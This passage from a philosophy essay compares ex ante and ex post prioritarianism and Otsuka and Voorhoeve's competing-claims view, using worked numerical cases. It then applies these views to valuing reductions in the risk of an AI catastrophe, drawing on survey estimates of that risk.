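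No risk remains once the coin has landed, so the ex ante and ex post formulas agree. With the square root as g, both rank the equal pair higher, so the ex ante prioritarian will choose 49 for both after heads, and she will do the same after tails. Before the toss, however, her four possible plans look like this:

| Plan | Lillian's expected well-being | Maya's expected well-being | Ex ante score |
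|---|---|---|---|
| Equal levels after heads and after tails | 49 | 49 | 14.000 |
| Unequal levels after heads only | 59.5 | 39.5 | 13.999 |
| Unequal levels after tails only | 39.5 | 59.5 | 13.999 |
| Unequal levels after heads and after tails | 50 | 50 | 14.142 |

She will carry out the plan in the top row, although the plan in the bottom row gives both people a better prospect and she ranks it highest before the toss. This violates what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, which rules out a plan if another feasible plan gives everyone a higher expectation. He shows that such a case exists for every strictly concave g. Ex post prioritarians violate the principle too, but that is less embarrassing for them because they do not base their view on people's expectations.

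The kidney lottery leads to similar trouble. Suppose the coin lands in Annabelle's favour, so that she will live and Beatrice will die if the hospital keeps to the result. Anyone who applies the ex ante formula to the two patients' current prospects will prefer to toss the coin again, and then again after that. Beatrice has already had her chance, but that makes no difference to the result because the formula includes only present prospects.

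A defender might say that the best plan for Lillian and Maya was never available, because the policymaker knew beforehand that she would not go through with it. Gustafsson answers that only her own moral theory would stop her, and that theory is what we are trying to assess. She could instead resolve before the toss to follow the best plan, and then keep to it. That satisfies the sequential principle in this case, but it has two drawbacks.

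After heads, she must put Lillian at 70 and Maya at 30 when both could have had 49. No uncertainty remains, and Maya loses 19 units so that Lillian can gain 21, which is the sort of exchange prioritarians object to. The only justification is that the coin might have landed the other way.

She also has to say from which moment people's expectations count. The toss is the starting point only because the example begins there. If each policymaker counts from her own first choice, the problem returns when one person decides after heads and another decides after tails. If everyone counts from the beginning of time, some of the expectations may not exist. Lillian might never have been born, and Gustafsson doubts that she has any level of well-being in a world where she never lives.

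A better, more modest defence is that the ex ante prioritarian never makes a single choice that is worse for everyone in expectation, and that she would bind herself before the toss if she could. Gustafsson's case also depends on a conflict of interests, since after the toss one person can gain only if the other loses. No such conflict arises when only Arthur has anything at stake, or when everyone fares alike in every outcome. In those cases the ex ante prioritarian maximises expected well-being, and her plans before a chance event agree with her choices after it. So Gustafsson shows that ex ante Pareto does not favour the ex ante view over the ex post view in general, but it still does in the cases where it was most persuasive.

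### One known victim or a hundred possible ones

Ex ante prioritarians give more weight to a death when they know whose it will be. Suppose, as before, that a person's well-being is 80 if they survive and 30 if they die early, and that g is the natural logarithm. If one known person is going to die, her expected well-being falls from 80 to 30 and the loss in g is 0.98. If 100 people each face a 1% chance of the same fall, the expected number of deaths is still one, but each person's expected well-being drops only to 79.5 and the losses in g add up to 0.63.

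| People at risk | Risk to each | Expected well-being of each | Total ex ante loss | Total ex post loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 50% | 55 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10% | 75 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1% | 79.5 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 79.99995 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

Most of the difference appears by the time ten people share the risk. However widely the risk spreads, the ex ante loss never falls below 0.625, so a known victim counts for at most 1.57 times as much as a statistical one. If γ is 2, the limit is 2.67 times.

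Stefánsson regards this preference for people in great danger as a strength. In an example he takes from an existing debate, a miner will die underground unless an expensive rescue saves him. The same money could instead pay for safety measures for 100 other miners, raising each one's chance of never having a fatal accident from 98% to 98.98%. The rescued miner would still face a 2% risk of a fatal accident later, so both options reduce the expected number of deaths by 0.98. Ex post prioritarians are indifferent between them, but Stefánsson thinks we should rescue the trapped miner.

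With the well-being levels used above, the ex ante prioritarian agrees, since the rescue scores 0.97 and the safety measures score 0.62. She would still rescue him if the safety measures protected 150 miners, but not if they protected 160. So she favors the known victim only up to a point, which seems more reasonable than a duty to rescue him however many miners the safety measures would protect. An ex post prioritarian can still object that a miner who dies in a later accident is no better off for having once had a 98% chance of avoiding it.

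Most people threatened by an AI catastrophe are like the 100 miners, because each of them faces a chance of early death and no one can say that any of them in particular will die. (People who are already dying are more like the trapped miner, and this affects how ex ante prioritarians assess a delay of AI that could have cured them.)

### Whose probabilities, and on what information

Whether a victim is known or statistical depends on what someone knows. Suppose that exactly one of 100 people carries a gene that will kill her early, and that a free test would identify her. The ex ante prioritarian puts the loss at 0.63 before the test and 0.98 after it, although nobody's fate has changed.

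Suppose she could spend the same money on another benefit worth 0.80 on this scale. She would choose that benefit if she went without the test, but the test would lead her to save the carrier instead, which is worth only 0.63 by her present standards. She therefore has a reason to refuse the test, even though the information is free.

She might reply that the weights ought to change, because we owe more to someone once we learn that they are certain to die. That would justify saving the carrier after the test, but it does not explain why the policymaker should prefer not to find out who the carrier is.

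One response is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anyone believes. Stefánsson says that the reason to help Ahmed is strongest if the chances are objective. The carrier's chance of survival was then arguably zero all along, and the test only revealed this. But in the kidney lottery, the coin toss must give both patients a real chance, even if physical laws already determine how the coin will land. Stefánsson therefore adopts theories on which objective chances between zero and one exist in a deterministic world. These theories would still have to explain why the coin gives Beatrice a real chance while the gene gives its carrier none.

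Objective chances would be especially hard to establish for AI. Suppose a woman's well-being will be 30 if there is a catastrophe and 80 if there isn't. She believes a catastrophe is as likely as not, while the policymaker puts the probability at 1%. Her expected well-being is 55 by her estimate and 79.5 by the policymaker's. With the logarithm, a small improvement in her prospects matters about 1.45 times as much on her estimate as on the policymaker's. An ex post prioritarian also needs a probability of catastrophe, but the priority weights depend on the well-being levels of 30 and 80, which are the same on either estimate.

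Even if we agree on the probabilities, we may disagree about whether a policy is better for everyone in expectation. According to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, the answer can depend on how we identify people, and almost every policy choice allows rival ways of doing so. If we identify Lillian and Maya by name, for example, the original gamble gives each of them the better prospect. If we identify them as "the winner" and "the loser", one has 70 for certain and the other has 30 for certain, so the gamble is no longer better for both.

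An ex ante prioritarian could insist on identifying people by name, but she would need a reason to prefer names to descriptions such as "the winner" and "the loser". The paper argues that ex ante Pareto amounts to a version of utilitarianism if a policy only has to be better for everyone under some description. If the policy must be better under every description, including these two, ex ante Pareto does not favour the gamble and gives ex ante prioritarians much less support against their rivals.

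### Claims that contractualists do not add up

Ex ante contractualists also look at people's prospects, but they do not add up small claims. Contractualism, in T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if we cannot justify it to others. In one of his examples, a technician called Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and stopping them would briefly interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. We should help Jones however many people are watching, because his claim is much stronger than any single viewer's. Under risk, ex ante contractualists measure a person's claim largely by how much an act would raise her expected well-being.

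Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies this view to charity. (AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets.) In one of its cases, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or the risks to the other 200. On average, helping the 200 saves two lives and helping Amy saves half a life. An ex ante contractualist would probably help Amy, because no one else has a claim nearly as strong as hers.

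Ex ante prioritarians would help the 200 people rather than Amy. They give Amy's claim extra weight, but they also add up the smaller claims of the others. With wellbeing levels of 80 and 30 and a logarithmic priority function, removing Amy's risk is worth 0.37 and removing the others' risks is worth 1.25 in total.

The same difference appears in the choice between bednets and reducing the risk of human extinction. Rethink Priorities considers an effort that lowers that risk by one part in ten thousand. This improves each living person's prospects very slightly, while bednets do much more for some of the children who might otherwise die of malaria. Future people don't help the case for reducing extinction risk, since any particular one of them is very unlikely ever to exist. Ex ante contractualists therefore generally favour the bednets. An ex ante prioritarian can't rely on the same reasoning,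 because billions of very small improvements may add up to more than a few large ones.

Rethink Priorities makes an exception for AI. If the probability of extinction from AI within the lifetimes of people now alive is high enough, and we can reduce it enough, even an ex ante contractualist should put reducing that risk ahead of malaria prevention. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people's estimates are high enough, and notes that estimates for the next few decades vary enormously.

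## The objection of Otsuka and Voorhoeve

Ex ante contractualists and ex ante prioritarians disagree about adding up small claims, but both start from each person's prospects. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think prospects are a good guide when only one person has something at stake, but a poor one when people's interests conflict. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009), they used this contrast to argue against ex post prioritarianism. One of Otsuka's later cases is also a problem for ex ante prioritarianism.

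### One patient and a group of patients

Their opening case, as Algander and Reisner retell it in *Prioritarianism and Single-Person Cases* (2016), concerns a young adult in perfect health. She learns that she will soon develop one of two impairments, with an equal chance of each. The slight impairment would make it difficult to walk more than 2 km. The very severe impairment would confine her to bed, though others could help her sit up and move her about in a wheelchair.

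She can have only one of two treatments, and she has to take it before anyone knows which impairment she will get. Treatment A works only against the very severe impairment. It would allow her to sit up on her own all day, though she would still need help to move about. Treatment B works only against the slight impairment, which it cures completely.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite survey data in which people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, and take this as evidence that both offer the same expected gain in well-being. They conclude that a morally motivated stranger choosing for the patient may share her indifference. If she slightly preferred treatment B because it offered her a better prospect, he could reasonably give her B.

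Porter (2012, *In Defence of the Priority View*) notes that this argument does not rely on respect for the patient's autonomy. The stranger is simply doing what is best for her in expectation. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also ask us to consider her fate without regard to how well off anyone else is.

Now suppose the stranger has to give the same treatment to everyone in a group. He knows that half will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one, and he knows who is in which half. Survey respondents favour treatment A here, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree.

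Otsuka and Voorhoeve's explanation is that the patient in the single case could gain from either treatment. If the stranger gives her B and she ends up bedridden, he can tell her that he was acting in her interest in a full recovery. He could not say this to the people in the group who were always going to develop the very severe impairment, because B could never have helped them. One person's gain does not make up for another's loss, which philosophers call the separateness of persons. But both of the single patient's possible futures are hers, which they call the unity of the individual.

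An example with invented well-being levels shows why ex post prioritarians can't agree. If the very severe impairment is at 10, the improved condition at 20, the slight impairment at 80 and full health at 90, each treatment offers an equal chance of gaining 10 units. With the square root as g, treatment A adds 1.31 if the patient needs it, while treatment B adds only 0.54. The ex post prioritarian therefore chooses A for the single patient as well as for the group. She would do so even if B offered a gain of 25 units and the patient asked for B because its expected gain was larger.

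Ex ante prioritarians avoid this difficulty because they agree with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about both cases. Both treatments give the single patient an expected level of 50, so ex ante prioritarians are indifferent between them, as she is. In the group, where everyone's fate is already known, they choose A because it helps the people whose prospects are worse.

### A gamble that is only just worth taking

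An ex post prioritarian might accept the result and say that treatment A is the right choice for the single patient. Otsuka and Voorhoeve grant her this for the sake of a second argument. They ask her to imagine one person who faces an equal chance of a gain and a loss unless a stranger intervenes to keep things as they are. She can set the sizes of the gain and the loss so that, by her own weighting, the gain only just outweighs the loss.

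For example, if g is the square root, the person might be at 64 and face equal chances of 101 and 36. The gamble scores 8.02 and staying at 64 scores 8, so the ex post prioritarian would allow the gamble.

The companion case has two people, each at 64. If the stranger doesn't intervene, there is a 50% chance that the first person rises to 101 and the second falls to 36, and otherwise nothing changes. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the possible loss matters more here than when a single person faced both possibilities, because the person who might suffer it has no chance of the gain and would end up worse off than the person who gains. They conclude that the stranger should intervene, although he was right not to in the single-person case.

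The ex post prioritarian cannot make this shift. She scores the risk to the pair at 16.02 and safety at 16, so she favours the gamble by the same small margin as before. Otsuka and Voorhoeve call this argument the crucial move of their paper.

Ex ante prioritarians do make the shift. As in Arthur's case, they let a single person take any gamble that raises her expected well-being, such as equal chances of 93 and 36 instead of a certain 64. If the possible gain belongs to one person and the possible loss to another, their expected levels are 78.5 and 50, and the square roots of these add up to 15.93. Two people with a certain 64 each would score 16, so an ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root would intervene.

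### Shared fates and opposite fates

Otsuka distinguished two objections to prioritarianism in *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012). The first is that prioritarians ignore prudential justifications, which appeal to what was in a person's own interest beforehand. The second is that they ignore individuals' competing claims. When two people have the same prospects, one objection can apply without the other, depending on how their outcomes are correlated.

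Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives an example of this kind in which Tom and Ted are each equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. We can either raise to 20 anyone who turns out to be at 10, or raise to 91 anyone who turns out to be at 80. These options have the same structure as treatments A and B, except that B now offers a slightly larger benefit. Each man's expected level is 50 under A and 50.5 under B.

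If Tom and Ted share a fate, they will both be badly off or both be well off. If they have opposite fates, one will be badly off and the other well off, but we don't know which. The table also includes the single patient and the case in which we know that Tom is the one badly off. It uses the square root for both prioritarian formulas and leaves out everyone else's well-being, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask.

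| Case | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian | Otsuka and Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom alone | B | A | B is reasonable |
| Tom and Ted, shared fate | B | A | B is reasonable |
| Tom and Ted, opposite fates | B | A | A |
| Tom and Ted, known fates | A | A | A |

Otsuka thinks ex ante prioritarians go wrong when the two men have opposite fates. They choose B because it gives both men better prospects, even though they know in advance that B will leave one man at 10 in order to benefit another who is already at 80. Their formula gives the same result here as when the men share a fate, because each man's prospect is the same in both cases.

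Ex post prioritarians reach the right answer when people face opposite fates, but only because they choose A in every case. They would choose A even for Tom alone, when nobody else could lose from B.

### How conflict strengthens a claim

Otsuka and Voorhoeve would replace both versions of prioritarianism with a view about competing claims. As in Adler's account of fairness, the strength of a person's claim depends on how much she would gain and how badly off she is. But it also depends on how she compares with other people whose interests conflict with hers. When only one person's interests are at stake, it is reasonable to do what is best for her in expectation, because no one has a rival claim. When helping one person means failing to help another, the worse-off person has the stronger claim to a benefit of the same size.

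Parfit points out that prioritarians can also speak of claims, and can say that Tom's is stronger than Ted's because Tom is at a lower level. The disagreement is about whether Tom's claim would be weaker if Ted did not exist. Parfit thinks it would be just as strong, for the reason he gave in his analogy of people who find it hard to breathe on a mountain.

The philosopher Roger Crisp described an example about orphans in which either treatment would be equally good for each child in expectation. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, say there is a decisive case against giving the orphans the treatment for the slight impairment. But they think the case against it is weaker than in their original group, because each orphan could at least be told that the treatment maximised her own expected well-being. So when claims compete, they give some weight to what they could say to each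 person beforehand and some to what they know will happen to someone.

This makes their view more flexible than either formula but less exact, because it doesn't specify how much stronger a claim becomes when someone better off has an opposing interest. It also faces the difficulty that the case of Lillian and Maya raised for Voorhoeve's compromise, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve would need to let the comparison between two policies depend on which other policies are available.

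In *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off than …*, Otsuka (2018) thinks that the goodness of a distribution, regardless of who occupies which place in it, matters in addition to what we can justify to each individual. He can therefore call an outcome bad even if nobody in it has a complaint, but his view also requires deciding how much weight to give that goodness.

The assumption of isolation also limits how much Otsuka and Voorhoeve disagree with prioritarians in practice. In Parfit's example, most people other than Tom and Ted are at 50. Treatment A would bring a man at 10 closer to them, so an egalitarian has a reason to choose it even for Tom alone. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this but object to the prioritarian's reason for choosing A. Voorhoeve compares their method to Galileo's in setting aside air resistance to study gravity. Their objection matters in practice mainly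 where comparisons with other people are irrelevant.

### Is treatment A unreasonable for one patient?

In one of the first replies, Crisp tried to show that the stranger may sensibly act as a prioritarian in the single case. According to *The Priority View* (Sanhueza Rodríguez, 2018), Otsuka and Voorhoeve answered that changing the stranger's decision is not enough, because their objection concerns the considerations that would justify it. They are right that Crisp does not answer their second argument, which starts from the assumption that the prioritarian may weight the single person's losses as she likes.

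Porter makes a fuller case for treatment A. He doesn't find it counterintuitive to save the patient from the possibility of a life spent in bed, even if B is slightly better for her in expectation. It might matter more to help her if her condition turns out to be worse.

Porter also questions the evidence that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite. They say a study found that people choose similarly for themselves and for a single stranger. But its respondents rated health conditions on a scale from death to normal health, sometimes imagining that they had the condition and sometimes that another person did. Porter replies that rating how bad a condition is for a stranger is different from judging which treatment the stranger ought to receive.

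Algander and Reisner go further and accuse Otsuka and Voorhoeve of begging the question. The surveys about a single patient show what people would want for themselves. To reach a moral conclusion, Otsuka and Voorhoeve must add a premise that ex post prioritarians deny, namely that it is always permissible to do what is best in expectation for the only person affected.

This charge seems too strong. Any counterexample to a theory relies on a judgement that the theory contradicts, and the judgement here is ex ante Pareto in its most plausible form. But Algander and Reisner are right that the surveys do little to support that judgement. Someone who thinks the stranger should choose A for the patient has no reason yet to give up ex post prioritarianism.

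Porter's most useful point is that the objection charges prioritarians with neglecting the unity of the individual. They do respect the separateness of persons when gains and losses fall to different people. Unlike utilitarians, they won't impose a loss on someone badly off merely because people who are better off would gain slightly more. If they make a mistake, it must be in failing to change their approach when the possible gain and the possible loss fall to the same person.

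(Some consequentialists understand separateness differently. *Competing Claims and Separate Persons* (2012) argues that it is enough to value each individual for his or her own sake, rather than as a means to a larger total. On that account, separateness affects what we should feel, such as regret for each person who loses out, but not which act is right.)

Otsuka and Voorhoeve support their objection with a variation on Nagel's family. The parents have one child instead of two, with an equal chance of being able-bodied or disabled, and they must move before they find out which. With Parfit's original figures, the child's expected level is 15 in the city and 17 in the suburb. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 2 chooses the city, as she did for two children. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parents have less reason to move to the city than they had with two children. If they choose the suburb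 and the child turns out to be disabled, they can say that they did so for the sake of that same child's chance to flourish.

Porter replies that a justification can be available without having any force. Suppose Emma has killed someone and deserves ten years in prison. We could instead give her a 50% chance of fifteen years and a 50% chance of immediate freedom. This gamble is better for her in expectation, and she bears the risk of the longer sentence and also has the chance of going free. Someone who believes in retribution will still give her ten years. Porter says that prioritarians may similarly think of justice as protecting people from bad outcomes, and so disregard the chance of gain that comes with the patient's risk.

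The comparison is weak because we don't normally punish people for their own good, whereas the stranger chooses a treatment for the patient's sake. Porter anticipates this and mentions Hegel's theory that punishment honours the criminal and so might be good for her, but this will persuade few people who don't already accept the theory. He also admits that his defence implies that a stranger who gives the patient the treatment with the higher expected benefit does her an injustice. It is hard to see what the injustice is if that treatment gave her better prospects and nobody else had anything to lose.

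So Porter shows that ex post prioritarians can hold their position consistently, but not that they have a good answer to the patient. His reply to the argument about a shift is less successful. To resist that argument, an ex post prioritarian has to say it makes no difference at all whether the person who risks the loss is also the one who might gain. Even someone who doubts that the patient should always get the better bet can find that hard to accept.

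### A view about outcomes only

The philosopher Martin O'Neill offers prioritarians two replies in *Priority, Preference and Value* (2012). They can reject the claim about the single patient by distinguishing personal value, which is what is good for her, from impersonal value, which is what makes the world go better. Or they can accept that the stranger may maximise her expected well-being, because prioritarianism is a view about the moral value of outcomes and other considerations may affect how he should act.

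The distinction between personal and impersonal value explains how treatment A could be morally better even though B is better for the patient, but it doesn't give us a reason to believe that A is morally better. The second response is more attractive, and one of Parfit's arguments supports it.

In Parfit's example, Jack could gain by living to 90 rather than 70, or lose by dying at 60. Suppose the possible gain is slightly more important than the possible loss. If the gain instead belonged to Jill, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would say that it was less important than Jack's loss. This cannot be right as a claim about outcomes, since it implies that twenty more years for Jack would be better than twenty more years for Jill. Otsuka and Voorhoeve must therefore be talking about what we ought to do, so their argument does not challenge the prioritarian ranking of outcomes.

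But this defence makes the ex post formula harder to use in policy. The formula ranks outcomes, but it also determines what a policymaker should choose when she doesn't know which outcome will come about. If other considerations can override it whenever people's interests don't conflict, a prioritarian needs to say when they do so and how strong they are.

### Parfit on actual and expected benefits

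Parfit himself points out that treatment A may be "expectably" worse for the patient, meaning worse in expectation, but there is an even chance that it will actually be better for her, which is the chance that she turns out to be badly off. He thinks we overlook this when we find it absurd to choose A. If she is unconscious and can't tell us what she would prefer, we may also think we ought to be more cautious on her behalf than she would need to be herself. If she is awake and asks for B, Parfit says we should respect her wishes, which a prioritarian can do by accepting autonomy as a separate moral principle.

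These points make treatment A look less strange, but they don't show that we must choose it when we have to decide for her. A permission to be cautious, like the one Bovens defends, doesn't rule out B, and neither does the fact that A might turn out better.

Parfit's main argument against distinguishing single patients from pairs is that adding Ted, whose fate is the opposite of Tom's, changes nothing from Tom's point of view. Each of A and B gives Tom the same chances of the same benefits whether or not Ted is there. If we choose B and Tom turns out to be badly off, he can make the same complaint in both cases. Otsuka thinks that we can answer Tom when he is alone by pointing to his better prospect. Parfit replies that we could say the same to Tom when Ted is there, and Otsuka agrees that it would then be no answer.

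The cases differ, though, in whether anyone benefits when Tom loses. If he is the only person involved and we choose B, he loses a gamble that he might have won, and nobody benefits. If Ted gains exactly when Tom loses, and vice versa, the choice that left Tom at 10 also raised Ted from 80 to 91. Only in this second case can Tom object that Ted needed the benefit less than he did.

Parfit considers a related reply, that A is certain to help someone badly off if the two men have opposite fates but has only an even chance of doing so if Tom is alone. He answers that a reason to produce a good effect for certain is also a reason to make it likely. If we should save ten lives rather than five, we should also prefer a one-in-two chance of saving ten to a one-in-two chance of saving five. This analogy doesn't quite fit, because when Tom is alone there is also an even chance that A does nothing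 and B benefits him. When the fates are opposite, A has the better result for a prioritarian whichever man is badly off. Otsuka can thus appeal to Dominance when the fates are opposite and to Tom's interests when he is alone.

In a more constructive answer to the argument about a shift, Parfit suggests that prioritarians should care about how well off people are in expectation as well as how well off they end up. In his example, Jack's life expectancy is 75 if he faces both the chance of living to 90 and the risk of dying at 60. If Jill has the chance and Jack has only the risk, his life expectancy is 65 and hers is 80. Jack is then worse off in expectation, which gives us a reason to protect him that we lack in the first case.

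One simple way to make this mixed view exact is to add the ex ante and ex post scores, though Parfit does not propose this. Suppose the people are again at level 64, and the possible levels are 96 and 36. The table shows how much allowing the gamble changes each score when g is the square root.

| Who faces the gain and the loss | Ex post change | Ex ante change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person faces both | −0.101 | +0.124 | +0.023 |
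| One person each | −0.101 | +0.015 | −0.086 |

The mixed prioritarian allows the gamble for one person and stops it for two, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve say she should, without comparing people with each other. This is the best reply, and it shows that the shift alone doesn't refute every kind of prioritarianism.

But adding the two scores doesn't distinguish shared fates from opposite ones. Each score stays the same when we change how Tom's fate is linked to Ted's, so their sum does too. Parfit accepts this because he thinks the link makes no moral difference. Anyone who agrees with Otsuka about Tom and Ted needs a principle other than these two formulas or a mixture of them.

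### When everyone's fate is the same

Parfit also imagines a world in which people's fates are tied together so that nobody can ever be better off than anyone else. It is equally likely that everyone will suffer greatly and that everyone will be very happy. We can either relieve some of the suffering or add a slightly larger amount to the happiness. Egalitarians might choose to add to the happiness, since neither option would reduce inequality. Parfit believes we should relieve the suffering, so he thinks the case supports prioritarians.

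Voorhoeve replied to Parfit that it may instead show that relieving suffering is more urgent than promoting happiness, however well a person's life is going as a whole. Parfit answered that some prioritarians give priority to people who are badly off at the time, not only to people whose whole lives go badly.

Parfit then compares a world where fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony with one where a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second world contains slightly more agony in total, but he thinks the first is clearly worse, and egalitarians can't explain why because neither world contains any inequality. However, different numbers of people exist in the two worlds, and Parfit says at the end of the article that his prioritarian principles don't apply when different people would exist, so the example can't settle much about a choice that affects a fixed group.

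If advanced AI would either kill everyone or kill no one, people's fates would be linked in much the same way. The following illustrative cases use invented figures and extend Otsuka and Voorhoeve's argument rather than report it.

Suppose that everyone alive will be at 80 if a government holds back a powerful AI system. If the government allows the system, there is a nine-in-ten chance that everyone reaches 88 and a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone at 30. Each person's expected well-being is 82.2 if the system goes ahead. An ex ante prioritarian therefore allows it. An ex post prioritarian who uses the logarithm holds it back, because the risky policy scores 4.370 per person and the safe one scores 4.382. (With the square root she would allow it, since her priority for the badly off is then too weak to outweigh the expected gain.)

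Nobody's interests conflict here. Each person faces the same chance of gaining 8 units and the same risk of losing 50, and no one would gain from anyone else's death. The government could tell each person beforehand that it was exposing her to the risk to improve her own prospects. By Otsuka and Voorhoeve's reasoning, humanity's situation is like the single patient's, and it would be reasonable to allow the system. Someone who gives up ex post prioritarianism because of their objection may lose a reason for caution about a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

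That conclusion depends on leaving out people from other times. The victims of the catastrophe would be worse off than people in the past who lived full lives, and an egalitarian who compares everyone who ever lives could count this as a reason not to allow the system. But past people have no stake in whether the government allows the system, so they have no claims that compete with the victims'.

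It also depends on everyone having the same stake in AI. Suppose instead that half the population would reach 96 if the system works as intended, because they own shares in it or have an illness it could cure. The other half would stay at 80 whether the system works as intended or the government holds it back. The catastrophe would still leave everyone at 30.

| Group | System held back | System works well (9/10) | Catastrophe (1/10) | Expected level if allowed |
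|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 80 | 88 | 30 | 82.2 |
| The half who gain | 80 | 96 | 30 | 89.4 |
| The half who don't | 80 | 80 | 30 | 75 |

The average expected level is still 82.2. With the logarithm, the ex ante prioritarian still allows the system, by a slightly smaller margin, and the ex post prioritarian still holds it back, by a slightly larger one. The change matters much more on the competing-claims view, because half the population now bears a one-in-ten risk of early death and gets nothing in return. The government can't tell these people that it is taking the risk for their sake, and they have worse prospects than the people who want the system.

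The claims of the half who don't gain can be outweighed. Each of them loses 5 units in expectation, while each member of the other half gains 9.4. If we add up claims, the government should hold the system back only if a unit lost by the first half counts for more than 1.88 times as much as a unit gained by the second. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's view doesn't determine whether it does, but it explains why the government now needs more than a favourable average.

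Claims could also conflict without any such division beforehand. If an AI disaster were certain to kill one person in ten and nobody knew who, each person might have the same prospect as in the original AI case. But the survivors would gain from a policy that killed the others, just as Ted gains from treatment B when Tom is badly off.

The government might remove the conflict between the two halves by making the half who gain share their benefits. If everyone would then reach 88 when the system works well, each person would again stand to gain from the risk she runs. Those who would otherwise gain nothing would need assurance of this sharing before the government allowed the system, since a promise the government might not keep would improve their prospects less.

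## What a small reduction in AI risk is worth to a well-off person

A government deciding whether to hold back an AI system weighs a possible gain against a risk. It can also lower the risk of catastrophe while changing little else, for example by paying for safety research. This slightly benefits everyone at risk. Prioritarians need to know how much that benefit counts when it goes to people who already expect good lives.

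### Two values for the same reduction

The well-off person in the earlier example will have a well-being of 80 without an AI catastrophe and 30 with one. If the probability of catastrophe is p, her expected well-being is 80 − 50p. A policy that lowers p by a small amount d raises her expected well-being by 50d, so a reduction of 0.1 percentage points raises it by 0.05 units.

A utilitarian counts those units at face value. The ex ante prioritarian multiplies them by the slope of g, written g′, at her expected level:

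ex ante value = g′(80 − 50p) × 50 × d

The ex post prioritarian starts from a score of (1 − p) × g(80) + p × g(30). The policy moves a probability of d from the second term to the first:

ex post value = (g(80) − g(30)) × d

The ex post value is the same for every p. Wherever the policy makes a difference, it replaces a life at 30 with a life at 80, and the ex post prioritarian values that replacement equally however likely a catastrophe was. The ex ante value rises with p, because a higher risk worsens her prospects and the ex ante prioritarian therefore gives more weight to any improvement in them.

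Suppose p is 5%, so her expected well-being is 77.5. If g is the logarithm, the ex ante value is 0.645 per unit of risk removed and the ex post value is 0.981, which is 1.52 times as much. With γ = 2, the ex post value is 2.50 times the ex ante value.

The gap reflects how well off each prioritarian treats her as being. The ex ante prioritarian weights her 0.05 units as if they went to someone at 77.5. The ex post prioritarian in effect weights them as if they went to someone at 51 if γ = 1, or at 49 if γ = 2. This ex post weight is the average over the 50 units between 30 and 80. It is much lower than the weight for someone at 30, because only the first unit would go to a person at that level and each later unit counts for less.

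The table shows how the comparison changes with the probability of catastrophe.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected well-being | Ex post value ÷ ex ante value, γ = 1 | Ex post value ÷ ex ante value, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.5 | 1.56 | 2.63 |
| 5% | 77.5 | 1.52 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 75 | 1.47 | 2.34 |
| 25% | 67.5 | 1.32 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 55 | 1.08 | 1.26 |
| 75% | 42.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 35 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

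The ranking reverses when the probability reaches about 58% if γ = 1, where her expected well-being is 51, or about 62% if γ = 2, where it is 49. Above these probabilities, the ex ante prioritarian cares more about a small reduction in risk than the ex post prioritarian does.

There has to be such a point. If a series of policies cut the risk from 100% to zero in small steps, the ex ante values of the steps would add up to g(80) − g(30), and so would the ex post values. The ex ante prioritarian assigns more of that total to the first steps, when the person is almost sure to die, and less to the last ones. This is why the two views agree about rescuing one doomed person but disagree about removing a 1% risk from each of a hundred people.

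### Estimates of the probability

The 5% in the example is the median answer that 1,321 AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question was about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some respondents gave much higher figures than the rest.

More recent estimates tend to be higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but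 that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI, and an estimate of 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Neither man specified extinction.

Researchers also put the survey question to 241 language models, which gave a median estimate of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of estimates between 3.5% and 15.8% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). This agreement probably adds little evidence, since the models learned from much the same human writing.

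All these figures are well below 58%. Even the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, a self-selected group, gave a mean of 50.5% before the event. Some people give higher estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who accepts this and expects a company to build it should put p above the crossing point. If she is also an ex ante prioritarian, she will value a small reduction in risk more than ex post prioritarians do.

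The chance p that a catastrophe will cut this person's life short is probably lower than the survey answers, because disempowerment might leave her alive and a catastrophe late in the century might come after her death. But the comparison doesn't require a precise estimate. For p between 1% and 25%, the ex post value is 1.3 to 1.6 times the ex ante value if γ = 1, and 1.9 to 2.6 times if γ = 2.

### A unit for someone poorer

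Suppose a government could instead spend the money to raise a poor person, who will otherwise be at level 40, by one unit. How many well-off people would have to receive a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk for the two policies to be equally good?

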